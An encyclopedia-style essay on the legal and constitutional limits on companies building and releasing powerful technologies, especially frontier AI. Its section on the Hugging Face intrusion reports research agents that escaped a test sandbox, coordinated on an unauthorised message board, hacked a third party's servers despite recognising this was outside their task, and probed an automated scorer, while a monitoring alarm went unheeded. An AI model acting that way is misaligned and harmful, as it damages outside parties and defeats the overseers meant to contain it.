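# Constitutional and legal limits on private companies' power to create and release new technical capabilities

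## What companies may build and release without permission

In most countries a company may develop and release a new technology unless a law forbids it. Legislatures have narrowed that freedom one industry at a time, and aircraft, medicines, pesticides and nuclear reactors now all need some form of official approval. Artificial intelligence is the newest candidate for such a requirement. A small number of companies, most of them American, train *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. (A capability here means something a technology can newly do, or can newly do cheaply or for many people.) A government's power to stop these companies depends on constitutions, statutes and executive powers, most of which are older than the technology.

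The freedom to do whatever the law does not forbid is an old legal default. Article 5 of the French Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen of 1789 states that "Nothing that is not forbidden by Law may be hindered", in the English text hosted by IHRDA, an African human rights organisation. The same article lets the law forbid only actions that injure society. The Czech constitution has a similar clause, and the German one protects a general freedom to act. The English judge Sir John Laws contrasted the citizen's freedom to do whatever the law does not forbid with the position of public bodies, which may do only what the law allows. An official who wants to stop a company must therefore first find a law that confers the power to do so. New capabilities usually have no legislation covering them, so the company may go ahead by default.

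### Creation, internal use and release

A law can apply to a technology at three stages: creation, internal use and release. Companies create an AI model through training, a long computation that adjusts a vast set of numbers, the *model weights*, until the model performs well. Internal use covers everything the company then does with the model on its own premises, including testing. Release means making the model available to others.

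In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) divides the process of building and releasing AI into three stages: assembling computing hardware, training and deployment. The first two belong to creation. Smith wants rules at every stage because rules on deployment alone miss earlier risks, such as a rival state stealing a powerful model trained in a poorly secured data centre. Nobody can inspect a capability before it exists, so legislators writing rules on creation rely on proxies such as the amount of computation used in training.

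Release takes two forms, and the law can undo only one of them. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet can shut the service down. Anthropic, an American developer, did so on 12 June 2026, when it disabled two models for all users worldwide within hours of an export-control letter from the Commerce Department, as the free-market think tank R Street recounted. The other form is publication of the weights. Anyone can then download the model or modify it, as Smith observes of Meta's Llama models, and whoever has a copy and suitable hardware can run it without the developer's help. A court could order the developer to take down the original file, but the order would not delete the copies. (Shutting down a hosted model does not undo everything either: customers keep whatever they have already obtained from it.)

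### Five kinds of limit

Nearly every legal limit on a technology is one of five kinds, or some mixture of them.

| Limit | How it works | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban | Nobody may do it | A shop may not sell cigarettes to children |
| Licence | Nobody may begin until an authority gives permission | A learner must pass a test before driving alone |
| Duty | Anyone may do it, but must take certain steps | A food maker must list allergens on the packet |
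| Liability after harm | Anyone may do it, but must pay for the damage it causes | A shopkeeper compensates a customer who slips on a wet floor |
| Stop order | An authority suspends an activity already under way | An inspector closes a kitchen that has rats |

A licence requirement reverses the default, so a company may not proceed unless the authority approves. A duty leaves the decision with the company and changes only how the company must carry it out. Liability gives a company that expects to pay for harm a reason to prevent it, though that reason weakens once the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay. Smith cites the severity of some possible AI harms as a reason to prefer licences to liability.

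The five legal controls differ more in when they apply than in how strict they are. Bans and licences apply before release. A stop order can work well against a hosted model, but it can do little once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. Liability can then compensate victims, but it cannot get the weights back.

### The unilateralist's curse

One argument for limits applies even if companies are neither greedy nor careless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody. All the members want only the common good, and each acts on an honest estimate of whether the step would do more good than harm. If the step is in fact harmful, the most optimistic member will still take it if they misjudge it badly enough, even when the group's average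 estimate is accurate.

Suppose five firms have each trained a model whose weights would be dangerous to publish, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. With ten such firms, it is about 65%.

If each of N agents has a chance p of erring, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Bostrom and colleagues derive p from a simple model in which each agent sees the true value of the step plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, then p is about 16%, and with four agents the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. The 10% in the example corresponds to a true value of about −1.28, a clearly bad release that a careful firm would still sometimes approve.

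This assumes that the firms' errors are independent, which is doubtful for AI developers because they hire from the same pool, read the same papers and run many of the same tests. If their errors coincided perfectly, so that either all five firms erred or none did, the chance of a dangerous release would fall from 41% to 10%. If half the time they all reached the same verdict from one shared test, and otherwise judged separately, the chance would be about 25%. But the expected number of firms that err stays the same, so when one firm errs, others are more likely to err too. A regulator who relies on the same flawed test will make the same mistake.

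Shared optimism raises p, each firm's error rate. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas noted in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), the working paper behind the article, that an optimistic bias can lead even a single agent to take a harmful step. If commercial hopes raised each firm's error rate from 10% to 30%, five independent firms would produce a dangerous release 83% of the time. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the curse directly to frontier AI companies and points out that even purely altruistic ones would be subject to it.

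Agents can counter the unilateralist's curse in several ways. Those who know about it can demand a margin of safety before acting. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, the best margin with four agents is one standard deviation. Agents can also agree to wait, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety at a conference at Asilomar the next February. Or they can defer to a common decision. In the five-firm example, a majority vote would approve the dangerous release less than 1% of the time, and a single authority no wiser than any one firm would approve it 10% of the time. Law is the usual way to create such an authority. However, a national law covers only one nation, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that the same problem may then arise among countries, with the most permissive one deciding.

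### The case for leaving companies free

Opponents of limits often call their position *permissionless innovation*. They believe people should be free to try new things by default, and that whoever wants to stop them should bear the burden of proof.

Their first reason is that requiring permission delays benefits, and that this loss is hard to see because people who would have gained from a product that never appeared usually don't know it, and so don't complain as victims of a bad product can. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who acted against prevailing opinion, such as the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, have mostly done good, and that a general rule of deference would further slow progress. In fields that deserve special caution, such as weapons, the post holds that the dangers are already well known and that rash altruists are a minor part of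 the problem. Bostrom and colleagues partly agree. They admit it is far from clear that their principle would have done more good than harm if everyone had followed it throughout history, and they suggest that the curse may at times have usefully offset too much deference. Commenters under the post replied that newer technologies increasingly have global effects that are hard to reverse, though others answered that people in every age have thought this about their own time.

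Another reason not to require permission is that regulators know less than developers. Even Smith, who favours licensing, writes that expertise in machine learning is in industry and universities and that the federal government lacks it. He also warns that overbroad rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies.

Opponents of licensing add that early harms are usually correctable, because software makers can repair flaws that people find after release. R Street applies this view to AI models, treating the discovery of a weakness as ordinary engineering and no reason for the state to intervene. Where harms can be corrected this way, liability and the occasional stop order are enough, and requiring a licence adds little protection.

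The arithmetic of the curse also partly supports these opponents. If a release is beneficial and each of five firms has a 10% chance of wrongly holding it back, all five hold it back only once in 100,000 cases, whereas a single authority with the same error rate blocks it one time in ten. If five such authorities must all consent, they block it 41% of the time. Adding vetoes makes a wrongful refusal more likely, just as adding firms that can act alone makes a harmful release more likely.

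A rough calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose one proposed release in a hundred is dangerous and the authority errs 10% of the time in either direction. The authority then does better than five independent firms only if a dangerous release does more than about 32 times as much harm as a beneficial one does good. If the authority knows less and errs 20% of the time, the ratio must exceed about 95. At an error rate of 41%, it stops no more dangerous releases than the firms would by themselves. These numbers are only illustrative and leave out the harm done by delay. A ratio of 32 is implausible for most software, but easily reached for a model that gives substantial help to someone building a weapon and whose weights nobody can recall.

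### Harm before release: the Hugging Face intrusion

A model can cause harm without being released, though both sides of that argument tend to assume that harm follows release. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack software when the AI agents under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver was an internal research model that the company had never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the tests would show the model's full abilities.

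According to OpenAI's accompanying technical report, the agents first accessed the public internet in these tests on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face's systems on 11–13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the connection on 21 July. It found no effect on its own customers' data. OpenAI, which called the episode a "warning shot", later quarantined the model's weights and delayed some training runs.

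OpenAI also missed earlier chances to respond. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm that staff traced to the tests, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these lapses, and OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

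Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. Some acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that Hugging Face lay outside the assignment, but went ahead anyway. The two accounts of their motive differ slightly. OpenAI stresses attempts to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked.

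METR's check was independent but limited. OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information, and the investigators had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7–13 July. METR says the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, though almost every transcript it reviewed came from those last seven days. Both periods exclude the training incidents in May.

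A law that applied only at release would not have covered the research model. Internal testing was also less protected than public release, since OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Defenders of permissionless innovation can fairly reply that the damage was limited and that the companies contained it without a licensing authority. But liability and stop orders both depend on someone outside the firm learning what has happened. Until 20 July, no authority could have known whose tests to halt unless OpenAI had been required to report the alarm of 27 June.

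## Constitutional provisions that restrict private technology

Most constitutions set up a government and limit its powers, and they leave private conduct to legislation. The US Constitution had almost no bearing on the Hugging Face break-in because the software agents that carried it out belonged to a private company. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, would have applied if federal officers had broken into the same servers. When a company's software breaks in, the victim has to rely on ordinary statutes and on suing for damages.

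### The state action doctrine

American courts call this rule the *state action doctrine*. The Supreme Court gave its classic statement in the Civil Rights Cases of 1883, when it struck down a federal law against racial discrimination in inns, theatres and railways. The Fourteenth Amendment says that no *state* shall deny anyone equal protection of the laws, and the Court concluded that this did not apply to private innkeepers.

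The exceptions are narrow. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Court applied the First Amendment to a company that owned and ran a town. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), it refused to do the same for a private operator of public-access television channels, because a private body counts as the state on this ground only if it performs a function that government has traditionally and exclusively performed. Training AI models is not such a function. A company may also count as the state when government compels its conduct or acts jointly with it, but an ordinary commercial release involves neither.

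In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its most capable model from the public and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) accepts that this may have been the responsible course, but objects that a single firm made such a consequential decision without public deliberation or accountability to anyone. American constitutional law treats it as an ordinary business decision.

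The main exception to the state action doctrine is the Thirteenth Amendment (1865), which says that neither slavery nor involuntary servitude "shall exist within the United States", except as punishment for a crime. The amendment bans these conditions no matter who imposes them, so it applied to plantation owners as well as governments. It also gives Congress power to enforce the ban. In *Jones v. Alfred H. Mayer Co.* (1968), the Supreme Court held that Congress could use this power against private sellers who refused to sell homes to Black buyers.

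Prohibition was another exception. From 1920 to 1933 the Eighteenth Amendment banned anyone from making, selling or transporting "intoxicating liquors". It did not define the term, so Congress set the limit by statute at 0.5% alcohol. In the spring of 1933, months before repeal, Congress narrowed the constitutional ban by a simple majority vote when it legalised 3.2% beer.

State constitutions sometimes restrict private parties more than the federal one does. California's includes a right to privacy, and in *Hill v. NCAA* (1994) the state's supreme court held that people can enforce it against private organisations. Outside the United States, constitutions restrict private developers in three ways: they ban a technology or order the legislature to control it, they let one private party assert rights against another, or they require the state to protect people from dangers that private parties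 create.

### Bans and mandates for particular technologies

The Swiss constitution (1999) has two articles on gene technology. Article 119, on human beings, bans "all forms of cloning" and any interference in the genes of human reproductive cells and embryos. It also bans surrogate motherhood, embryo donation and trade in human reproductive material. Article 120, on animals, plants and other organisms, requires the Confederation to legislate, taking account of safety and "the dignity of living beings", but contains no ban itself.

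Even the flat prohibitions in Article 119 of the Swiss constitution are written as principles that the federal legislature must follow. They therefore apply to clinics and biotechnology firms mainly through a statute, the Swiss Confederation's *Reproductive Medicine Act* (1998), which makes cloning a crime and leaves the licensing of clinics to the cantons. (The Act is older than the current constitution because the previous one had a similar article.) If parliament passed too lax a statute, no Swiss court could strike it down for breaching Article 119, since Article 190 requires courts to apply federal statutes. The check on parliament is political, since 50,000 citizens can force a referendum on a new law.

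Swiss voters have since both tightened and loosened these limits. In November 2005 they approved a transitional provision to Article 120 that kept genetically modified crops out of Swiss agriculture for five years. Parliament has extended that moratorium several times by ordinary statute. In June 2015 voters loosened Article 119, which had let clinics create only as many embryos as they could implant at once. That limit had made it impractical to test embryos for serious hereditary disease before implanting them. The amended article lets clinics create as many embryos as the treatment requires, but it keeps the bans on cloning and on altering embryos.

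The plainest ban is in Austria's *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich* (1999), a constitutional act "for a nuclear-free Austria". Section 2 forbids building plants that produce energy by nuclear fission and starting up any that already exist. The only existing plant was a finished reactor at Zwentendorf, which voters had narrowly rejected in a referendum in November 1978. The section has no exceptions and does not specify whom it binds, so it applies to utility companies as much as to the state. The federal government must enforce it.

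According to the Nationalrat's *Bericht und Antrag des Verfassungsausschusses* (1999), the report of the parliamentary committee that drafted the act, a 1978 statute already contained the same ban. The committee wanted a constitutional act so that abandoning the policy would require a two-thirds majority. It also found a gap in international law. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons forbids Austria to make or own them but, unlike the treaty against biological weapons, does not require it to stop others from doing so on its soil. Section 1 of the act closes that gap.

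Nobody has built a nuclear power station in Austria since the constitutional ban of 1999. Section 2 rules out every fission power plant, including designs that nobody had built at the time. A popular petition, *Energieangebot erweitern* ("Widen the energy supply"), calls for limiting section 2 to the fission of uranium and its products, and for permission to build research prototypes. The ban does not cover reactors in neighbouring countries, so section 4 requires laws that make foreign polluters compensate Austrian victims where possible.

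Chile instead protected people from a technology without banning it. In October 2021 it amended Article 19 of its constitution to say that scientific and technological development must serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. The amendment also requires legislation to give special protection to brain activity and the information derived from it. *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026) reports that no legislator voted against the amendment and very few abstained. The sponsors had first wanted five new "neurorights", including rights to free will and to fair access to mental enhancement, but the legislators had trouble defining terms such as "mind" and settled for a general clause.

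One of the sponsors, the former senator Guido Girardi, then brought the test case. He had bought an Insight, a headset that records the brain's electrical activity, from the San Francisco company Emotiv. Under the free licence he chose, Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud and he could not export them. According to *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* (Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, 2024), the company argued that he had consented, that he could withdraw his consent, and that any data it kept for research was anonymous.

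Chilean law lets people bring a constitutional complaint (the *recurso de protección*) against private parties as well as the state, so Girardi did not have to wait for a statute to implement the amendment. On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court found that Emotiv had violated his mental integrity and privacy. It ordered the company to delete his data, and told the public health institute and the customs service to make sure the sale of the device complied with Chilean law.

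The second order had little effect. In 2024 the health institute concluded that the Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv sold it for research and personal use, and so fell outside the institute's ordinary powers. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* reports that the bill to implement the amendment had passed the Senate but was still in committee in the lower house in April 2026. Four and a half years after the amendment, no regulator was clearly responsible for consumer headsets or the scores and profiles their software computes.

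Belisario and colleagues call the amendment redundant because Chile's constitution already protected privacy and mental integrity. They argue that a new way to violate a right does not create a new right, just as a new weapon does not change the right to life. They also fault the judges for relying on a law about research on human subjects when data-protection law already gave Girardi a right to deletion. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues reply, in effect, that data-protection law covers only data that can identify someone, while brain data that are anonymous today may become identifiable as techniques improve. On the facts of this case, the sceptics have the better argument, since the older law could have produced the same deletion order. But the amendment may still influence legislation. In 2026 a committee of the lower house gave general approval to several bills on children's use of online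 platforms, one of which invokes the constitutional protection of brain activity, according to CNN Chile's *¿Fin a la adicción a las redes sociales?*.

### Rights that apply between private parties

Girardi could use his constitutional rights against a company directly. Lawyers call this *horizontal effect*, as opposed to the "vertical" relation between citizen and state. South Africa's 1996 constitution provides for it in section 8(2), which says a right binds a person or a company "if, and to the extent that, it is applicable", given the nature of the right and the duty it would impose. If a court finds a right applicable, it must look for ordinary law that gives effect to it and, if there is none, develop the common law.

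In the *Juma Musjid* case (2011), a private religious trust wanted to evict a public school from its land. The Constitutional Court held that the trust had a duty not to impair the pupils' right to education, although the duty to provide that education fell on the state, not the trust. The trust got its eviction order after the provincial government had arranged for the pupils to go elsewhere.

On that reasoning, a South African court could well order a developer to stop a hosted service that exposes people's private data. It would be much less likely to make a developer prove a model safe before release, because that would be a duty to act and the judges would have to invent the safety standard themselves.

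German courts get a similar result indirectly. In 1950 Erich Lüth, an official in Hamburg, called for a boycott of a film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the Nazi propaganda film *Jud Süß*. The film companies obtained a court order barring him from calling for the boycott, under a provision of the Civil Code on harming others in ways contrary to good morals. In 1958 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned the order. It held that civil judges must interpret such open-ended provisions in light of constitutional rights, in this case free speech. The right therefore constrained the film companies only through the way judges interpreted the Civil Code.

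The effect is stronger where a private party controls access to something important. In 2018 the same court upheld a nationwide stadium ban that a German club had imposed on a football fan, but held that an operator who opens matches to the general public may not exclude one person without an objective reason. If an AI company cut off a customer from a service that everyone else could use, the customer might try the same argument.

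Horizontal effect works well in disputes over data or access, where an identifiable person has suffered a wrong that the company can still put right. It is poorly suited to the publication of dangerous model weights, because nobody can say at the time of release whom they might harm, and a lawsuit afterwards comes too late.

### The state's duty to protect

Under German constitutional law, the state must also protect people's lives and health from dangers that private parties create. This duty affects companies only through the laws and licences that result from it. Its best-known application to a new technology is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), which concerned a fast-breeder reactor, designed to produce more nuclear fuel, in the form of plutonium, than it uses.

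In December 1972, the authorities issued a first partial construction permit for the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, West Germany, and the owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. In *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1977), the regional administrative court of appeal, OVG Muenster, agreed with him on the main point. The judges thought the Act's licensing provision was unconstitutional insofar as it allowed fast breeders, and they wanted parliament to set more concrete criteria because of the stakes of a plutonium industry. They referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court, which held that the provision was constitutional.

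The Constitutional Court agreed that the legislature must make the crucial decisions in fundamental areas, especially where they affect basic rights. The decision whether to use nuclear power is one of these, because it has far-reaching effects on citizens' freedom and living conditions. But in the Court's view, parliament had already made this decision, including for breeder reactors, when it passed the statute. Parliament did not have to list the possible risks or declare that it accepted them. It could let the executive assess them, because the executive is better placed to keep adjusting safety measures.

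The statute allowed a licence only if the operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". To decide whether this wording was too vague, the German Federal Constitutional Court compared three ways to write a technical standard. If a law refers to generally recognised technical rules, officials need only find out what most practitioners accept, but the rules lag behind the technology. If it refers to the state of the art, general acceptance is not required, but officials and judges have more difficulty establishing the facts. A reference to existing scientific knowledge is the most demanding, because precautions must keep pace with research. The Court preferred this changing standard to fixed rules, which it thought would hold back both technical progress and safety.

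The Court then considered the risk that remains after every precaution, which German lawyers call *Restrisiko*, or residual risk. The statute did not tolerate foreseeable damage, but it allowed a licence even though nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and lower still the worse the possible harm. The judgment gives no figures, but one simple way to apply the principle is to hold expected deaths constant. Officials who accept a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an accident that kills ten people could then accept only 1 in 10 million for one that kills 10,000. As Rybski explains, citizens must accept residual risk as part of living in a society, provided that the law meets the Court's conditions, and the Court has consistently applied the idea since.

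New developments may still oblige Parliament to re-examine its decision, and every organ of the state must try to recognise dangers in time. But the political branches judge whether a danger has become probable, and courts may not substitute their own view.

The political branches did return to the question. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982), the report of a parliamentary inquiry into whether the reactor should start up, contains a recommendation and a dissenting one from the minority. According to Marth's *The Fast Breeder SNR 300*, the builders finished the plant in 1985. By then the party governing the state of North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power. Although the constitution allowed the reactor, the state government stopped it by never granting the operator its final permit, and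 the project ended in March 1991.

If a German court applied Kalkar to frontier AI models, it would probably treat the decision to permit a technology with catastrophic risks as one for parliament. The scientific standard would be harder to transfer, because nobody yet has an accepted method for showing that an AI model is safe, whereas reactor engineers could at least calculate how a core behaves. Read strictly, a duty to take every precaution that science considers necessary might block all licences. To avoid this, an authority would have to fall back on the practice of the leading companies, the weakest of the Court's three standards.

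The European Court of Human Rights has been more demanding where a state has long known of a danger and done little. *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (January 2025) concerned the illegal dumping, burying and burning of waste in Campania, much of it by organised crime. The court found that Italy had violated the right to life by failing to respond with due diligence, and that scientific uncertainty about the pollution's effect on any particular resident did not excuse this failure. The court gave Italy two years to produce a strategy, with independent monitoring and public information.

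People in Europe could use this reasoning against a government that ignored strong evidence of danger from AI models, but the Italian residents had decades of evidence, and nobody has that for a model still in training. Americans cannot make even this argument under the federal Constitution. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that officials did not violate a young boy's constitutional rights by failing to remove him from his violent father, because the Constitution does not generally require the state to protect people from private violence. Congress may regulate AI developers, but the Constitution does not require it to.

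### Would a constitutional provision on AI work?

Few proposals would amend a constitution. Brazilian legislators have proposed adding neurorights to the federal constitution, but Diário do Nordeste's *Direito à privacidade no cérebro* describes the debate as embryonic, and the proposal concerns brain data and, at most marginally, AI models. Chile is regulating AI by ordinary statute. *Propuesta que regula la IA avanza a su debate en sala* (Mora, 2026) reports that the bill, which follows the European Union in setting stricter duties for riskier systems, was still before the Senate in late 2026. Stanger uses the word "constitution" more loosely, for a federation of libraries and other civic institutions that would run small AI systems under local control. The first 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1–1.5 billion over three years. They might give people an alternative to the big developers,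 but they would not stop a developer from releasing anything.

Suppose a country copied the Austrian model and forbade anyone to train an AI model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. An inspector can see a reactor being built, but a ban on this capability would need a proxy, such as a limit of 10^26 operations for training. If the computation needed to reach the same capability halved each year, it would fall to one thirty-second of the original amount after five years, and the most dangerous models could fall below the limit. Updating the limit would take a two-thirds majority in Austria. In the United States, it would normally take two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states.

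The Eighteenth Amendment set no alcohol limit and left that decision to Congress, which later raised the limit to allow beer again. An AI clause could make this kind of loosening harder by letting a simple majority of the legislature lower the threshold at which restrictions apply, but requiring a two-thirds vote to raise it.

A Swiss-style mandate would need amending less often. Article 120 has kept its wording since 1999, while parliament has changed the statutes that carry it out. But a legislature can fail to act on a mandate, as Chile's has so far. A right that individuals can enforce, as in Chile, depends less on the legislature. The remedy in the Emotiv case worked, though, because one company held all the data, and once a developer has published a model's weights, no single company holds all the copies.

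A national ban on AI would be easier to get around than one on nuclear power. A reactor across the Austrian border stays there, but people in Austria can use a foreign-trained model over the internet. A constitutional clause that banned only training would move the work to another country. To keep such models out of Austria, the clause would also have to cover supply and use, so it would apply to many more people.

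Belisario and colleagues doubt that constitutions, or even statutes, are the right tool for fast-moving technology. They prefer technical guidelines and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision and flexible rules. This is a good objection to putting numbers into a constitution but a weaker one to a short mandate, because a constitutional text, unlike guidelines, survives a change of government and can outrank the speech and property rights that developers might otherwise use against a statute. The most likely place for such a mandate in the United States is California, where several leading developers have their headquarters and voters can amend the state constitution by a simple majority, though a federal law could still override the result.

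### Companies' own "constitutions"

AI companies have also begun to write "constitutions" for their models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page constitution setting out the values and behaviour it intends its model Claude to have. OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec. Company employees write most of these texts, with some outside consultation, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. The companies use them to shape how a model answers its users. The texts do not determine whether a company may train or release a model, and no legislature has voted on them.

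Anthropic's constitution for Claude is company policy. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* points out that Anthropic "writes it, interprets it, enforces it, and can rewrite it tomorrow", with no outside body to check the company if it departs from its principles. The constitution instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, but Anthropic decides whether that instruction stays in the next version.

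Anthropic decides which models its constitution covers. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, observes that the company wrote it for its general-access models, exempted some specialised ones, and has said that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded the use of Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Abiri notes that the company relied on limits in its contract rather than on the constitution.

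Abiri would like the public to draft such documents, and Anthropic tried something similar in 2023. It and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a model. The resulting list overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public list showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's list, and performed as well on language and reasoning tasks. Anthropic's 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment. Even a text written by the public would remain company policy unless a law required the company to follow it.

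An overseer that the company sets up has the same weakness. Facebook created an Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions on users' posts, and eventually gave it more than $200 million in funding. In January 2025, according to Stanger, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board.

A constitution that a developer publishes for its AI models can still have some legal effect through ordinary law. American consumer-protection law forbids companies from deceiving their customers, so the Federal Trade Commission could bring a case against a developer that falsely claimed to train its models on the document. The developer could avoid this by changing the document before it changed its practice.

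## Constitutional rights that protect developers

The US Constitution places few limits on private developers, but it restricts the governments that regulate them, and companies can enforce those restrictions in court. A developer fighting a ban or a licence requirement would probably claim that the government had censored its speech, taken its property or denied it a fair procedure. The speech claim is the most likely to defeat a whole law. Since the late 1930s judges have upheld almost any economic regulation that has a rational basis, but they require a much stronger justification when a government restricts speech.

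| Test | What the government must show | When courts use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational basis | Some conceivable legitimate reason | Ordinary business regulation |
| Intermediate scrutiny | An important interest, a rule that fits it reasonably well, and other ways left open to communicate | Speech rules that do not depend on what the speech says |
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule | Speech rules that depend on content |
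| Prior restraint standard | Grave harm that is nearly certain and immediate | Orders that forbid publication in advance |

A company therefore gains a lot if it can persuade a court that its product is speech. In Bet On It's *LLMs and SCOTUS*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that almost all regulation of language models is unconstitutional because they produce words. He still expects the Supreme Court to side with the government. One of his readers objected that most potential rules, such as those on safety testing and data retention, apply to what companies do rather than what their models write. The case for speech protection also differs depending on whether a law applies to the code engineers write, the weights training produces or the text a model generates.

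### Computer code

The main precedents on code come from encryption cases. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining how it worked. The government classed encryption software as a munition, so he needed an export licence before he could post the program online. He sued, and in 1996 a federal district court agreed that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The judges did not extend this protection to object code, the translated version that a machine runs (Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025).

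The 1999 *Bernstein* opinion has no legal force, though people often cite it as proof that code is speech. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and decided to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its export rules a few months later, the rehearing never took place, and the district court eventually dismissed the case. California's leading AI developers therefore cannot rely on the opinion as binding law, even though they are in the Ninth Circuit's territory.

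Two other appeals courts did leave precedents. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that judges must consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but applied intermediate scrutiny because the copyright law behind the order targeted the unlocking rather than anything the code might tell a reader.

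The newest ruling gives programmers less protection. A 2018 New Jersey law makes it a crime to give the digital files for 3D-printing a firearm to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, challenged the law. On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit ruled for the state in *Defense Distributed; Second Amendment Foundation, Inc. v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, with an opinion by Judge Krause (2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the judges agreed that the First Amendment can protect code, but found that the company had not alleged enough facts to show that its own code was expressive.

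In April, the Third Circuit declined to rehear its ruling upholding New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files (Knapp, 2026). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". If the Third Circuit's approach stands, a developer would have to explain at the outset what its files express and to whom. That would be fairly easy for a training script published with a research paper, but much harder for a file containing a trillion model weights.

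### Model weights

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train and run AI models, but not the weights. Engineers write the algorithms in ordinary programming languages, read each other's versions and learn similar ones in graduate courses, but nobody discusses weights number by number. The weights are instructions to a machine, which makes them more like the object code that the *Bernstein* judges left out of their ruling. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper. Architects and engineers communicate ideas through the building's plans, but the First Amendment does not protect its lift shafts and fire exits. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) and *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) reach the same conclusion about weights.

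The comparison with object code is not conclusive. It rests on a withdrawn opinion, and the Second Circuit remarked in *Corley* that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would still be a novel. Researchers also download weights to study how models work. (Biologists study viruses too, of course, and that doesn't turn a virus into a message.)

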